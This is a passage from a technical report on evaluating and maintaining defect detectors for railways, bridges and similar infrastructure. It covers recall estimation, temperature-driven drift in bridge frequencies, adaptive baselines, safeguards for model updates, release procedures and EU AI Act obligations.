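Planting 30 defects of each type would reveal the weakness, since the detector would flag about five of the rare type and all 30 of the other. The plain average recall, 58%, is too low because rare defects make up half of the planted set. Weighting the two recall rates by each type's share of the 180 confirmed defects, only four of which are rare, gives 98%. This is too high because most of the rare defects are missing from the records. A better method is to divide the number of confirmed defects of each type by the recall for that type. Four divided by one sixth is 24, and 176 divided by one is 176, which gives the correct total of 200.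 This method fails for any type that the detector never finds or that nobody thought to plant.

### Comparing two separate searches

A second inspection can find defects that nobody thought of planting. Walking crews or an ultrasonic train could search part of the network without seeing the detector's alerts. The share of their finds that the detector had also flagged is then an estimate of its recall. *Capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to count animals, goes one step further and estimates how many defects both searches missed. If the searches are independent,

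missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both.

*MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports counts that can be used in this calculation. For four months, an image-and-language model watched ten cameras in an underground mine for breaches of safety rules, such as a missing helmet, while inspectors monitored the same cameras. Of 96 confirmed breaches, the model alone found 64, both found 25, and the inspectors alone found seven. The formula gives 64 × 7 / 25, or about 18 breaches that both missed, for a total of about 114. The model flagged 25 of the 32 breaches the inspectors found, so its estimated recall is 78%, with an interval from roughly 61% to 89%. The paper does not include these estimates.

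The inspectors watched for only 18 hours a day. This does not bias the estimate if the model's recall was the same during the other six hours, but it makes the inspectors look worse than they were.

A bigger problem is that both searches used the same pictures. In earlier tests, the model's errors were concentrated in scenes with poor light, glare, obstructions or distant workers, and people probably struggle with those too. Suppose there were 100 breaches in such scenes, and the model caught 20% of them and the inspectors 5%, independently of each other. Both would have found one, the model alone 19 and the inspectors alone four, leaving 76 that neither found. Subtracting these finds from the trial's counts leaves 24 breaches in clearer scenes found by both, 45 by the model alone and three by the inspectors alone, from which the formula estimates that both missed about six more. In total,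 both would have missed about 82 breaches in addition to the 96 confirmed, and the model's recall would be only 50%.

The formula can also overestimate misses if inspectors deliberately look where the model is weak, because this shrinks the overlap between their findings and the model's. A camera and an ultrasonic probe share fewer blind spots than two people looking at the same screen, but they detect partly different defects, which also reduces the overlap. Capture-recapture is more useful for showing that the detector misses defects than for proving that it misses few.

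### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods are meant to estimate a detector's accuracy from its output alone. The simplest, average confidence, uses the mean probability the detector gives its chosen answers. If that is 95%, the estimated error rate is 5%. Zang and colleagues show why this estimate tends to be too optimistic when conditions change. A detector can remain confident while its answers get worse.

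Their alternative compares the detector's outputs with the class proportions in labelled data from the training stage. In a simplified two-class example where 20% of those labels were targets, the software assigns the label "target" to the 20% of new signals with the highest target probabilities, and "no target" to the rest. The average gap between each probability and its assigned label is the estimated error rate. A refined version counts only gaps above a cut-off, which engineers set so that the method gives the right error rate on labelled validation data.

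Zang and colleagues tested this on 71 groups of recordings from a coastal radar in China under varying sea conditions. They trained each of eight detectors on one group and estimated its error rate on the other 70. With two classes, the refined method's estimates were off by 2.17 percentage points on average, compared with 32.17 for average confidence. These averages give equal weight to each band of true error rates, so the many easy cases do not dominate. With five classes, the errors rose to 6.20 and 38.28 points.

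This is a large improvement, but the method estimates the overall error rate instead of recall. In the running example, the detector has a recall of 90% and is wrong on 1.02% of windows. If it missed every defect and raised the same number of false alerts, it would be wrong on 1.20%. An estimate that is typically off by two points is too imprecise to detect this difference of 0.18 points. The method may be more accurate when error rates are this low, but it would need to be far more accurate.

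The method also assumes that the class proportions have not changed since training. Repairs and ageing change them on a railway. If the number of defects doubled and the detector found them all, the method would count the extra alerts as errors.

Zang and colleagues also acknowledge that mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a detector confidently flags 200 defect-free windows and misses all 200 defects. It labels the correct share of windows "defect", so the estimated error is close to zero. More generally, they note that unlabelled data and a detector's outputs do not determine its true accuracy without further assumptions. A sudden rise in the estimated error could still be a good reason to bring forward an audit, but a low value should not replace one.

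## Adapting to drift without learning damage as normal

Sensors age, seasons change and operators replace parts, so without updates a detector usually raises more false alerts over time. Updating it on recent data can prevent these alerts, but if the data contain gradual damage, the updated detector may treat that damage as normal. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on label errors doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the inputs stay the same.

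### Four causes of change

| Cause | Typical sign | Useful check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor ageing | One sensor departs from its neighbours | Clean, recalibrate or swap the sensor | Repair it and discard the affected readings |
| Weather or traffic | Many assets change together, then change back | Compare with temperature, humidity and traffic records | Adapt |
| New type of defect | Readings unlike anything in the training data | Field check | Add expert labels and retrain |
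| Deterioration | One asset changes steadily and doesn't recover | Field check | Repair, and keep the old baseline until then |

These signs are only rules of thumb. For example, sensors from the same batch may age together, and the shared drift in their readings may look like the effect of a change in the weather.

These causes also overlap with the categories of drift in the machine-learning literature. Besides changes in the data and in what the data mean, Naveed and colleagues describe *label drift*, a shift in how often a model gives each answer. They note that it rarely happens without other kinds of drift. Deterioration fits this description because it makes defects more common and also changes the signals.

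Installation also affects the signal. *DUPLE*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, compared optical-fibre recordings of people climbing wire mesh, barbed wire, a wall and a spiked net. The signals differed in strength, frequency and pulse shape although the event was the same. Reattaching a fibre during maintenance could cause a similar change on a single fence.

### How temperature imitates damage and hides it

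Bridges have natural frequencies, the rates at which they vibrate when traffic or wind disturbs them. Damage usually lowers these frequencies by making the bridge less stiff. Temperature also affects them by freezing the soil at the supports and changing the stiffness of the material itself, according to *One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge*.

At Z24, a Swiss bridge that researchers damaged on purpose, air temperature ranged from −9 °C to 36 °C. Gowdridge, Dervilis and Worden (2022) report in *On the application of topological data analysis* that temperature changed the bridge's natural frequencies by about 30%, while damage changed them by only about 7%. Hughes and colleagues attribute the high frequencies in the coldest periods to the deck stiffening.

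Brincker, Andersen and Zhang (2002), in *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, measured how each stage of damage changed the bridge's frequencies. They treated temperature effects as negligible because the tests took place over a short period. Lowering a pier by 95 mm reduced the first frequency from 3.88 to 3.69 Hz, or 4.9%. After the last tests, in which engineers broke steel tendons inside the concrete, the first frequency was only 1.3% below its original value, but the fifth had fallen by 7.8%. A system that tracked only the first frequency could have missed serious damage. The researchers also point out that frequencies reflect stiffness rather than strength.

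If a cold spell raised the first frequency by 10% while the pier was 95 mm too low, the reading would be about 4.06 Hz, higher than the healthy bridge's 3.88 Hz in mild weather. An alarm triggered by low frequencies would miss the damage. Warm weather can cause false alarms instead. One bridge in *Dynamics of Civil Structures, Volume 2* had a vibration frequency of almost 0.230 Hz at night and 0.217 Hz by day, when higher temperatures and heavier traffic both lower it. That daily fall of about 6% is larger than the fall caused by lowering the Z24's pier.

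Peeters and De Roeck (2001) addressed this by modelling how the Z24's frequencies varied with temperature while the bridge was healthy. A reading outside the model's confidence interval probably has a cause other than temperature, such as damage. In the cold-spell example, a good model would predict about 4.27 Hz, so a reading of 4.06 Hz would stand out as too low.

Such a model works only for conditions that its training data cover. Data collected between May and September include no frost, and in many bridges the relationship between frequency and temperature changes abruptly near freezing. The model may also need to account for more than temperature. *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) examined 14 natural frequencies of KW51, a 115-metre steel railway bridge in Belgium. The way the frequencies moved together depended on temperature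 and humidity, including when both were high, which is rare in Belgium. A detector trained without data from that combination could wrongly flag its effects as damage.

Seasonal changes can also remove a vibration from the data. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) reports that one lengthwise vibration disappeared as the deck expanded. If software numbers the frequencies from lowest to highest and the third disappears, the fourth would become the new third and be compared with the old one.

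Engineers can sometimes choose a measurement that temperature affects less. *Investigating the influence of damage and frost on the strain mode shapes* reports that temperature can completely hide even severe damage. It therefore uses the pattern of strain along a steel railway bridge, measured with 80 optical strain sensors, because this pattern can be almost insensitive to temperature.

Gowdridge and colleagues compared the shape formed by the Z24 bridge's first four frequencies in freezing, cold, warm and damaged conditions. The damaged readings had the most distinctive shape, but only after the researchers divided each group's score by its number of readings. The damaged group had the fewest readings, so this division favoured it, and the ranking is weaker evidence than it seems.

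### A baseline that follows the damage

An operator without a good temperature model might let the baseline follow the readings. Suppose a system compares each day's reading with a baseline and raises an alarm if the gap reaches 3 units. It then moves the baseline 5% of the way to the new reading. If damage raises the reading by 0.1 units a day,

tomorrow's gap = 0.95 × today's gap + 0.1.

The gap between the reading and the baseline stops growing at 2 units, because the baseline then rises by 5% of the gap, or 0.1 units, each day, as fast as the reading does. The alarm never sounds, although the reading rises by 36.5 units in a year. With a frozen baseline, the alarm would sound on day 30.

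In general, the gap settles at r/a, where r is the daily rise and a is the share of the gap that the baseline closes each day. With a at 5%, the system misses any steady damage that adds less than 0.15 units a day. With a slower baseline, the system catches slower damage but raises more seasonal false alarms. The table shows the effects of damage and season separately, on the assumption that the season moves a healthy reading 5 units above and below its yearly average.

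| Daily movement of the baseline | Gap from damage settles at | Damage alarm | Largest gap from the season |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% (frozen at the average) | keeps growing | day 30 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 10 | day 36 | 4.3 |
| 2% | 5 | day 46 | 3.3 |
| 3% | 3.3 | day 76 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 2 | never | 1.6 |

Only the 3% baseline catches the damage without a seasonal false alarm, and it would miss damage that progressed half as fast. Seasonal change moves the reading by up to 0.086 units a day, nearly as fast as the damage does, so speed alone doesn't reliably distinguish them. Someone who could alter the data could also exploit this weakness by changing the readings slowly enough for the system to adapt.

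### Input tests and error tests

An input-based drift test compares recent signals with a reference set, for example by their average strength or spread. It needs no labels, so it can give a result the same day. A new camera that darkens every picture would trigger it almost immediately. But if defects in the running example doubled from 200 to 400, a test on the whole month's data would probably miss the increase, because only another 0.2% of the windows would change.

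With so much data, the test can also react to harmless changes. If the 100,000 windows were independent, a shift in their average of 1% of the normal spread would be statistically significant. It makes more sense to test each asset separately and base the limit on the size of change that matters.

How much a change matters also depends on the detector. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied five detectors of attacks on industrial control systems in *Where Does Detection Fail?*. They set each detector's threshold so that 1% of normal training readings exceeded it. In later recordings from one plant, 78% to 80% of normal readings exceeded the threshold for four of the detectors, but only 1.3% did for the fifth. A test for changes in the raw signals would give the same result for all five.

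An error-based test checks whether the model's mistakes have become larger or more frequent. *Learning, fast and slow* (2025) applies this test to models of industrial processes. Engineers measure the usual size of a model's errors, set limits around it, and investigate when later errors exceed them. This is easy when a sensor soon measures the value that the model predicted, but a defect detector's errors aren't known until a reviewer, a crew or another inspection has checked its findings.

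Reviewers can notice extra false alerts fairly soon. If a new type of rail clip doubled the false alerts in the running example, a random sample of that month's alerts would show precision falling from about 15% to 8%. Extra misses take much longer to appear. Suppose that the detector has long missed 20 defects a month, and that each month a tenth of all the defects it has missed so far come to light some other way. The operator then receives about 20 reports a month. If the detector suddenly starts missing 60 a month, the number of reports rises only gradually:

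| Months after the change | Reports of missed defects that month |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 24 |
| 3 | 31 |
| 6 | 39 |
| 12 | 49 |

Chance alone would often move the count by four or five, so the first month's increase would look ordinary. After six months, misses have tripled, but the reports have not doubled. A detector retrained monthly would have been updated six times by then. The labels that arrive first may also be misleading, because crews can confirm an obvious break sooner than a slow crack.

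An input test can start an investigation early, and an error test gives better evidence that the detector has become less accurate, but neither test identifies the cause.

### Hold the adaptation, then find the cause

*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends that when operating conditions change, the system should suspend its anomaly decisions, retrain on data from the new normal conditions and then resume. If engineers know about a change of settings in advance, they can schedule the retraining. This makes sense in a factory where somebody has just changed the speed of a machine. On a bridge, the change could be damage, and the system would then stop raising alarms while it learned to treat the damage as normal.

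An infrastructure operator should find the cause before retraining:

1. **Detect the change.** Compare each asset's recent readings with its last approved baseline, and use any labels that have arrived.
2. **Hold the adaptation.** Stop the baseline from moving and keep new machine labels from the affected assets out of training. Leave the alarms on, using the last approved baseline. Set a deadline for the diagnosis, since false alerts may build up in the meantime.
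3. **Diagnose the cause.** Check neighbouring sensors, weather, traffic and maintenance records. If these don't explain the change, send a crew.
4. **Accept or reject the new normal.** Accept it only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause. Record that evidence and which assets and conditions it covers.

For the diagnosis, *Learning, fast and slow* checks whether the current inputs match operating conditions that the models already know. A bridge operator could do the same. If a strange reading comes at −12 °C and the records contain nothing below −5 °C, the cold or damage could explain it. If it comes in conditions the records cover, such as 10 °C and ordinary traffic, the operator should send a crew.

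A field check has to be able to find the suspected damage. Inspectors in the Purdue trial missed many cracks, so a quick look that finds nothing is not enough to treat the new readings as normal. Waiting for the weather to return to earlier conditions can provide better evidence, but it is safe only if any repair that might be needed can be delayed that long.

The railway bridge KW51 shows why experts should review even the first baseline. According to *Monitoring data for railway bridge KW51 in Leuven, Belgium* (2020), engineers strengthened the connections of the bridge's diagonal members after observing damage. Monitoring began in October 2018 and the work lasted from May to September 2019, so the early recordings may come from a damaged bridge. A model that treated them as healthy could have raised an alarm about the repair. Because the repair was documented, engineers had good reason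 to accept a new baseline afterwards.

If the operator rejects the new baseline, they need a copy of the one from before the change began, which may be well before anyone noticed. In the moving-baseline example, a detector with a frozen baseline raises the alarm on day 30. By then, the adaptive baseline has moved about 1.4 units towards the damage. If the operator accepts the new baseline, it still has to pass the release tests, like any other update.

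### Comparing the safeguards

A frozen reference run beside the adaptive model records the total change. The adaptive model can handle everyday alerts, and a large difference between the two can trigger the procedure above. The frozen reference needs a wider limit to allow for the seasons. With a seasonal swing of 5 units either way, the operator in the example would raise the limit from 3 to 8 units. The reference would then detect the damage on about day 80, earlier or later depending on the season.

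Limiting how far the baseline can move has a similar effect. If it can move at most 5 units from its approved value, the gap reaches 3 when the reading has risen by 8, which is also on day 80. The limit has to apply to the total movement. A limit of 0.1 units a day would not help, because the baseline can follow the damage without moving faster than that. Restarting the count at each monthly update would not work either, because the damage adds only about 3 units a month.

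A model of how the structure responds to temperature can help detect damage sooner. If the model removed the whole seasonal effect, a frozen baseline could use the original limit of 3 units and raise the alarm on day 30. If it removed 90%, a limit of 3.5 units would be enough, and the alarm would come on day 35. Physical knowledge can also rule out some explanations. For example, if frost stiffens a bridge, it cannot explain a fall in frequency. But a model fitted while damage is developing may attribute the damage to the weather, which is a good reason to keep a frozen reference as well.

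Another option is to pause updates during alarms. Shi and colleagues tested this on their five detectors with three sets of recordings, 15 combinations in all. The reference described each detector's normal prediction errors, and the software recalculated it every hour from a 12-hour window unless alarms were unusually frequent. They compared how well the results separated attacks from normal operation:

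| Policy | Mean AUC |
|---|---:|
| Never update the reference | 0.751 |
| Always allow updates | 0.759 |
| Update only where a check recommends it | 0.809 |

The check used no attack labels. Its rule was to update a detector if the detector's typical errors were more than ten times their nominal level, and to leave it alone if they were below three times that level. All eight combinations below the lower threshold got worse when updated. In the worst case, AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.518, little better than chance. Of the seven combinations above the upper threshold, four improved when updated, one of them from 0.450 to 0.785, and three got slightly worse.

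Updating therefore produced large gains on some recordings and large losses on others, even though the overall difference between never and always updating was small. But the check required the whole recording, which a live system would not have, and a long attack could itself trigger the recommendation to update. The rule also did poorly on short batch processes, where only 5 of the 17 recordings it selected improved.

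Pausing did not always prevent the reference from absorbing an attack. It would probably work even less well against slow deterioration, as in the moving-baseline example, where no alarm ever sounds and so the system would never pause.

### Adapting to each new batch

*Test-time adaptation* changes a model while it is in use, using the unlabelled data it is judging. Some methods recalculate the model's internal averages for each batch. Others adjust its weights to make its answers more certain. Sun and Fink (2025) warn in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* that a fault detector can learn from faulty data in the batch as if they were normal and become less able to detect the fault.

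Over many batches, a model that adjusts itself to be more certain can also collapse and give almost every input the same answer. The objective allows this because entropy, the measure of uncertainty, falls to zero if the model is completely sure that every window is sound. Such a model would miss every defect, but its confidence would be high, and so would its overall accuracy, because defects are so rare. Planted defects would reveal the problem, and the operator could then restore a saved version.

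Sun and Fink separate data on operating conditions, including control settings and the environment, from sensor readings that show how the equipment responds. A change in operating conditions does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. The model learns to reconstruct normal data and treats large reconstruction errors as possible faults, using a different method of adaptation for each group of data. Sun and Fink report substantial improvements over existing methods in two studies of industrial flow facilities.

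On a railway, temperature, train speed and axle load would belong to the first group, and vibration to the second. This separation depends on accurate measurements. If a thermometer slowly drifts, the model could adapt to a temperature change that didn't happen. Normal readings in the second group can also change with the conditions, so the model still needs to adapt to them somewhat. A frozen reference would show how much of the change the model had adapted to.

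### Borrowing experience from another bridge

A newly monitored bridge has no record of how it behaves in frost, but a similar bridge may have one. *Transfer learning* uses labelled data from one structure to help classify readings from another. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (Poole, Dervilis and colleagues, 2025) combines it with active learning, which triggers inspections where the model's classifications remain uncertain despite the transferred data.

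They built three versions of a laboratory bridge with a three-metre deck, moving the supports between versions. They cooled the first from 15 °C to −15 °C and the second from 15 °C to −5 °C, twice each. For the second cycle, they covered the deck with wet fabric, which froze and stiffened it. They tested the third bridge only at room temperature. To imitate damage, they lowered the 30-kilogram deck's natural frequencies by attaching masses of 21.6 or 64.4 grams.

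The method first matches the healthy readings of the two bridges:

converted reading = (reading − new mean) / new spread × old spread + old mean.

Suppose the new bridge's healthy frequency averages 10 Hz with a spread of 0.2 Hz, and the old bridge's averages 12 Hz with a spread of 0.3 Hz. A reading of 9.6 Hz on the new bridge is two spreads below normal, which converts to 11.4 Hz on the old bridge's scale. The model then adjusts this conversion as inspections provide labels. The chance that it triggers an inspection is the entropy of its prediction divided by the highest possible entropy.

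The four tasks transferred experience from the first bridge to the second, from the second to the first, and from each of these to the third. Poole and colleagues repeated each task 100 times. In the two tasks with changing temperatures, the model requested far fewer labels than one trained only on the new bridge:

| Transfer | Labels requested with transfer | Labels requested without transfer |
|---|---:|---:|
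| First bridge to second | 10.2% of readings | 23.4% of readings |
| Second bridge to first | 12.0% of readings | 31.5% of readings |

The final classifications were nearly as good as they would have been if every reading had been labelled. Much of the reduction in labelling came from fewer requests to inspect the healthy bridge. A few labels for minor damage also helped the model recognise more severe damage, for which it had examples only from the other bridge.

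Transfer to the third bridge was less reliable. The initial conversion used only 14 healthy readings, and an estimate of the spread from so few is typically wrong by about a fifth. On average, the model still recovered once it had labels. But when the first bridge was the source, the worst tenth of runs performed worse than the model without transfer at some stages. In a version that gave the initial conversion more weight, labels barely corrected the worst conversions.

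The method also assumes that the new bridge is healthy at the start. If it is already damaged, the conversion matches readings from its damaged state to the other bridge's healthy readings. The method also does not keep to an inspection budget, so it could use up the available inspections before serious damage appears. The readings from the damaged state came after the temperature cycles, apparently at room temperature, so they do not test the hardest case, in which frost raises a damaged bridge's frequencies back to normal.

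## Testing and approving each model update

After experts correct a detector's mistakes, engineers must update the detector with those corrections and check whether the update made anything worse. An update that reduces false alerts can also make the detector miss a type of crack it used to find.

### Four ways to apply a correction

| Method | What changes | Time to take effect | How to undo it | Risk of forgetting |
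|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | One number | Immediate | Restore the old number | None, but a higher threshold can hide a whole defect type |
| Edit stored examples | The detector's record of normal appearance | Seconds to a minute | Restore a saved copy | Low, unless a defect gets into the record |
| Retrain periodically | The weights | Days to months | Restore the old version | High if old examples are left out |
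| Train continuously on a larger model's labels | The weights | Minutes to days | Restore an old version, if one was saved | High, and it returns with every update |

Moving the threshold is the simplest change. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) cites a method by Vishwakarma and co-authors that uses people's answers on flagged items to adjust the threshold, with a guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate. An operator should check which error the guarantee limits, because researchers who study unfamiliar inputs often use "false positive" for an unfamiliar item that the system accepts as normal. For a defect detector, that would be a miss.

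To limit false alerts, engineers can set the alert threshold using the scores of sound windows. Suppose experts confirm that 999 randomly chosen windows are sound, and engineers set the threshold at the tenth-highest score among them. A new sound window is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%, of scoring above the threshold. This is an average over many possible samples, and the rate for a particular sample can be higher. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 1%, engineers would have to use the fifth-highest score.

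The limit holds only while sound windows keep scoring as they did in the sample, and it doesn't cover misses. A new threshold also cannot change the order of the scores, so if a type of crack scores lower than 5,000 sound windows, the detector cannot flag it without flagging those 5,000 as well.

### Editing the stored examples

Some detectors compare each new picture with a stored collection of normal examples, called a memory bank. PatchCore, the detector that Abbas and colleagues studied, divides a picture into 784 patches and describes each with 1,536 numbers. A patch's score is its average distance from the nine most similar patches in the bank. The picture's score is the highest of its patch scores.

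If an expert says a flagged picture is normal, the software adds the picture's patches to the bank, and similar pictures then get lower scores without retraining. The recommended version has a novelty gate, which adds only the patches that are further from the bank than a typical normal patch. If an expert finds a defect in an unflagged picture, the software removes five stored patches close to the picture's most isolated patch.

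Abbas and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, such as toothbrushes, metal nuts and tiles. For each kind, they put 70% of the test photographs into a pool for review and kept the other 30% apart. That 30% never entered the bank or influenced the threshold, so it provided an independent test of the corrections. The study used 20 different splits, with up to 30 corrections in each. No experts took part; the software took every answer from the benchmark's labels, so the simulated reviewer was always right.

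Without the gate, about 13 corrections raised the AUC for toothbrushes from 0.826 to 0.972 on held-out pictures. Averaged over all 15 kinds, AUC rose by about 0.014, but four kinds, including pills and tiles, got significantly worse. With the gate, the average gain was about 0.019 and only one kind got significantly worse. Even for the kinds that got worse on held-out pictures, results on the reviewed pictures improved, because the bank now held copies of those pictures. An operator who tested only on corrected windows would therefore have missed the decline.

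The gate looks useful, but Abbas and colleagues designed it after studying these failures, so a new dataset would be a fairer test. The simulation also used only pictures that the detector had got wrong. Real reviewers would also have to check correct alerts, and they would rarely see a miss.

The corrections hardly helped even when the simulated reviewer pointed out misses. For toothbrushes, correcting only misses slightly lowered AUC. In an earlier single trial, removing the stored patches that had produced the low scores cut AUC from 0.811 to about 0.55, because normal pictures relied on the same patches. The method can clear false alerts, but there is little sign that it can teach a detector to find a new kind of defect.

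The software is also sensitive to wrong labels. If a reviewer calls a cracked rail normal, the software adds the crack to its bank of normal patches. One such mistake can add as many as 784 patches, ten times as many as a bank built from ten pictures holds. The novelty gate could make this worse, because the patches that show the crack are the least like the bank and so the most likely to pass. In the running example, reviewers wrongly dismiss 18 real defects a month, and each dismissal could make similar defects harder to detect. To undo a mistake, the operator needs a saved copy of the bank, because the software discards patches at random once the bank is full.

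### Retraining on corrected labels

Retraining can teach a detector new defects, but it takes longer. Wu and colleagues retrained their mine-safety model four times before its trial in the mine. In each round, the mine's inspectors reviewed uncertain predictions and typical failures, corrected the labels and added 500 clips to the training set, which started with 13,079. The work was simple because inspectors only had to choose one of 35 safety rules or "no violation". Accuracy rose from 69.84% to 77.21%, while a model without the new clips stayed near 69.9%.

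The gain is promising, but the paper does not state which test set produced these figures, or whether it was separate from the added clips. If the test set included some of those clips, the model could have memorised them. The starting figure matches 602 correct answers on the original test set of 862 events. The final figure doesn't match any whole number out of 862, so it may come from another test set or an average of several runs.

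All the footage came from one mine. Wu and colleagues give only overall accuracy for the four rounds, so performance on some rules may have fallen. The later four-month trial, in which recall was estimated by capture-recapture, used only the final model. It is evidence that the finished system works, but it doesn't show how much the retraining contributed.

Retraining can also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses an ability it learned earlier. Training adjusts weights the model uses for many kinds of defect. If the new examples include no cracked welds, nothing in the training discourages changes that make the model worse at finding them. The risk is highest when engineers train the old model further on only the latest corrections.

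Mixing in old examples helps, but a random mixture can leave out a rare defect. If one in 1,000 archived examples shows a particular defect, a run with 500 randomly chosen archived examples has about a 61% chance of including none that show it. Engineers can avoid this by including every confirmed example of a rare defect in every run.

Another option is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Wu and colleagues used it in their first stage of training. Removing the additional weights restores the original model. While in use, they can still make the model miss defects it detected before, so the new version needs the same tests as any other.

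### Training on a larger model's labels

Some engineers train on labels from a larger model instead of expert labels. Manjah, Bary and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Data-Efficient Stream-Based Active Distillation for Scalable Edge Model Deployment*. A small "student" model runs on each camera, and a "teacher" model about 20 times larger runs on a server. The camera stores roughly the top tenth of its pictures, those in which the student is very confident about at least one object. It then chooses a varied subset by repeatedly adding the picture least like those already chosen. The teacher labels this subset, and the system trains the student on those labels as if they were correct.

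The method was tested on footage from 15 road-traffic cameras. Training on a varied subset worked about as well as training on eight times as many pictures, and after enough training the student models could outperform the teacher model. People had marked 16,877 vehicles in the 2,450 test pictures, so the test did not depend on the teacher model's labels, but nobody checked the labels used for training.

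Researchers in Belgium have made the same approach part of a camera system designed for Infrabel, which manages the country's rail network. The system is meant to protect people, not to find track defects. *Real time, Explainable, and Edge Deployable AI for Securing Public Environments* (2022) comes from an Infrabel project called "Field Worker Protection with AI". In a related project, *Feedback Driven Multi Stereo Vision System for Real-Time Event Analysis* (2025), researchers recorded three construction sites of a Belgian railway construction company for one to two hours each, and railway experts labelled part of the recordings for future research. The published method doesn't include a routine expert check of the labels that update a system in service.

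Using this method to find track defects would be riskier. General-purpose models already recognise vehicles well, but there may be no equally good teacher for rare rail defects. The camera is also more likely to keep pictures in which the student detects something with high confidence. If the student misses the only crack in a picture, the camera will probably discard the picture, and the teacher cannot correct the miss. The operator would need experts to check a random sample of all the pictures the camera takes, including those it discards.

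### How a better average can hide a lost defect type

Suppose the 200 monthly defects in the running example are of three types, and engineers have trained a new model to replace the old one.

| Type | Defects a month | Found by the old model | Found by the new model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Surface cracks | 150 | 135 | 146 |
| Loose fastenings | 40 | 36 | 39 |
| Internal splits | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 180 | 185 |

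The new model raises 800 false alerts, down from 998. Its overall recall has risen from 90% to 92.5% and its overall precision from 15% to 19%, but it misses every internal split. Setting a minimum recall for each defect type would stop this update.

Testing the model on rare types takes time. To show with 95% confidence that recall for internal splits is above 90%, the model would have to find every split in a test set of 29. At nine confirmed splits a month, the operator needs more than three months to collect that many.

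Comparing the old and new models on the same defects can reveal a loss sooner. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to find a defect that the other missed. If seven defects were each found by only one model, the old model would then find all seven by chance once in 128 comparisons. With three such defects, it would find all three once in eight. That result is weak evidence of a real loss, but an expert should still examine each of the three defects and try to find out why the new model missed it.

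### A release procedure

An operator could take each update through these steps:

1. Record the origin of every label, including who or what gave it, the model version, whether the reviewer saw the machine's score and how any crew checked the site.
2. Quarantine machine labels and unreviewed alerts, and keep them out of training until an expert has checked them.
3. Test the new model on a protected set of expert-labelled windows that never enters training. Set the minimum recall for each defect type before looking at the results.
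4. Run the new model beside the old one for at least a month. Keep acting on the old model's alerts, and have experts review any window that only the new model flags.
5. Have someone who did not train the model approve the exact weights, threshold and stored reference data, and record any known weaknesses.
6. Release the update on part of the network first, and watch whether the alerts match what the tests predicted.
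7. Roll back to the complete previous version if results cross a limit agreed in advance, and investigate afterwards.

The protected set should include defects that crews, drivers or other inspections found without the detector's help, because the old model would score 100% on a set built only from its own past alerts. Engineers should also keep whole sites out of training, not just single windows. A train that passes every week takes many pictures of the same crack, and a model trained on one picture could recognise the others.

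Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. Suppose engineers try 20 candidate models that each have a true recall of 90%. If the models' errors were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one found all of 30 test defects by luck. It helps to give the training team only a summary of the results and to replace some test items regularly. Similarly, when test pieces will be used again in blind trials, ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) allows the people tested to receive overall statistics but no details of the defects.

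Running both models adds review work only for windows that the new model alone flags, because experts already review the old model's 1,178 alerts. If there are 200 of these windows, they take up 200 of the 322 spare reviews. In the example, the first month would produce nine confirmed internal splits that only the old model had flagged. But a defect type that occurs ten times a year has a 43% chance of not appearing in a given month, so the protected set is still necessary.

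After a rollback, the operator also has to deal with the bad version's records. If that version ran for two months, it missed about 20 internal splits, which could enter the next training set labeled as sound track. Engineers should quarantine all labels from those months and run the old model on the stored recordings. At its usual recall, it would find about 18 of the 20 splits.

An immediate correction, such as an edit to a memory bank, skips all these tests. An operator can instead apply the edit to a copy of the detector and release the copy after it passes them. In the meantime, staff can close false alerts by hand.

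### Binding law in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act by a regulation of 8 July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope reports that the new date for high-risk AI built into products is 2 August 2028.

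Under the Act's original 2024 text, the critical-infrastructure category covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A detector that protects a gas pipeline could fall into this category. The category does not include railways. Instead, the Act amends the EU's rail interoperability directive so that future rail rules must take the AI requirements into account. A track-defect detector is therefore probably not directly subject to these duties.

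Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in service must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against such feedback loops. A system has this problem if it records defects it missed as "sound" and then trains on those labels. The article does not specify what share of labels experts must check.

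Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. The article does not require a person to approve every update.

After a substantial modification, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. For example, if the provider documented monthly retraining with fixed tests and limits, retraining within those limits would not need a new assessment, but replacing the cameras with fibre sensors probably would. An operator that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties,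 so it should find out what the original plan covers before retraining.

### Guidance for control systems and nuclear inspection

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is non-binding guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and signals.

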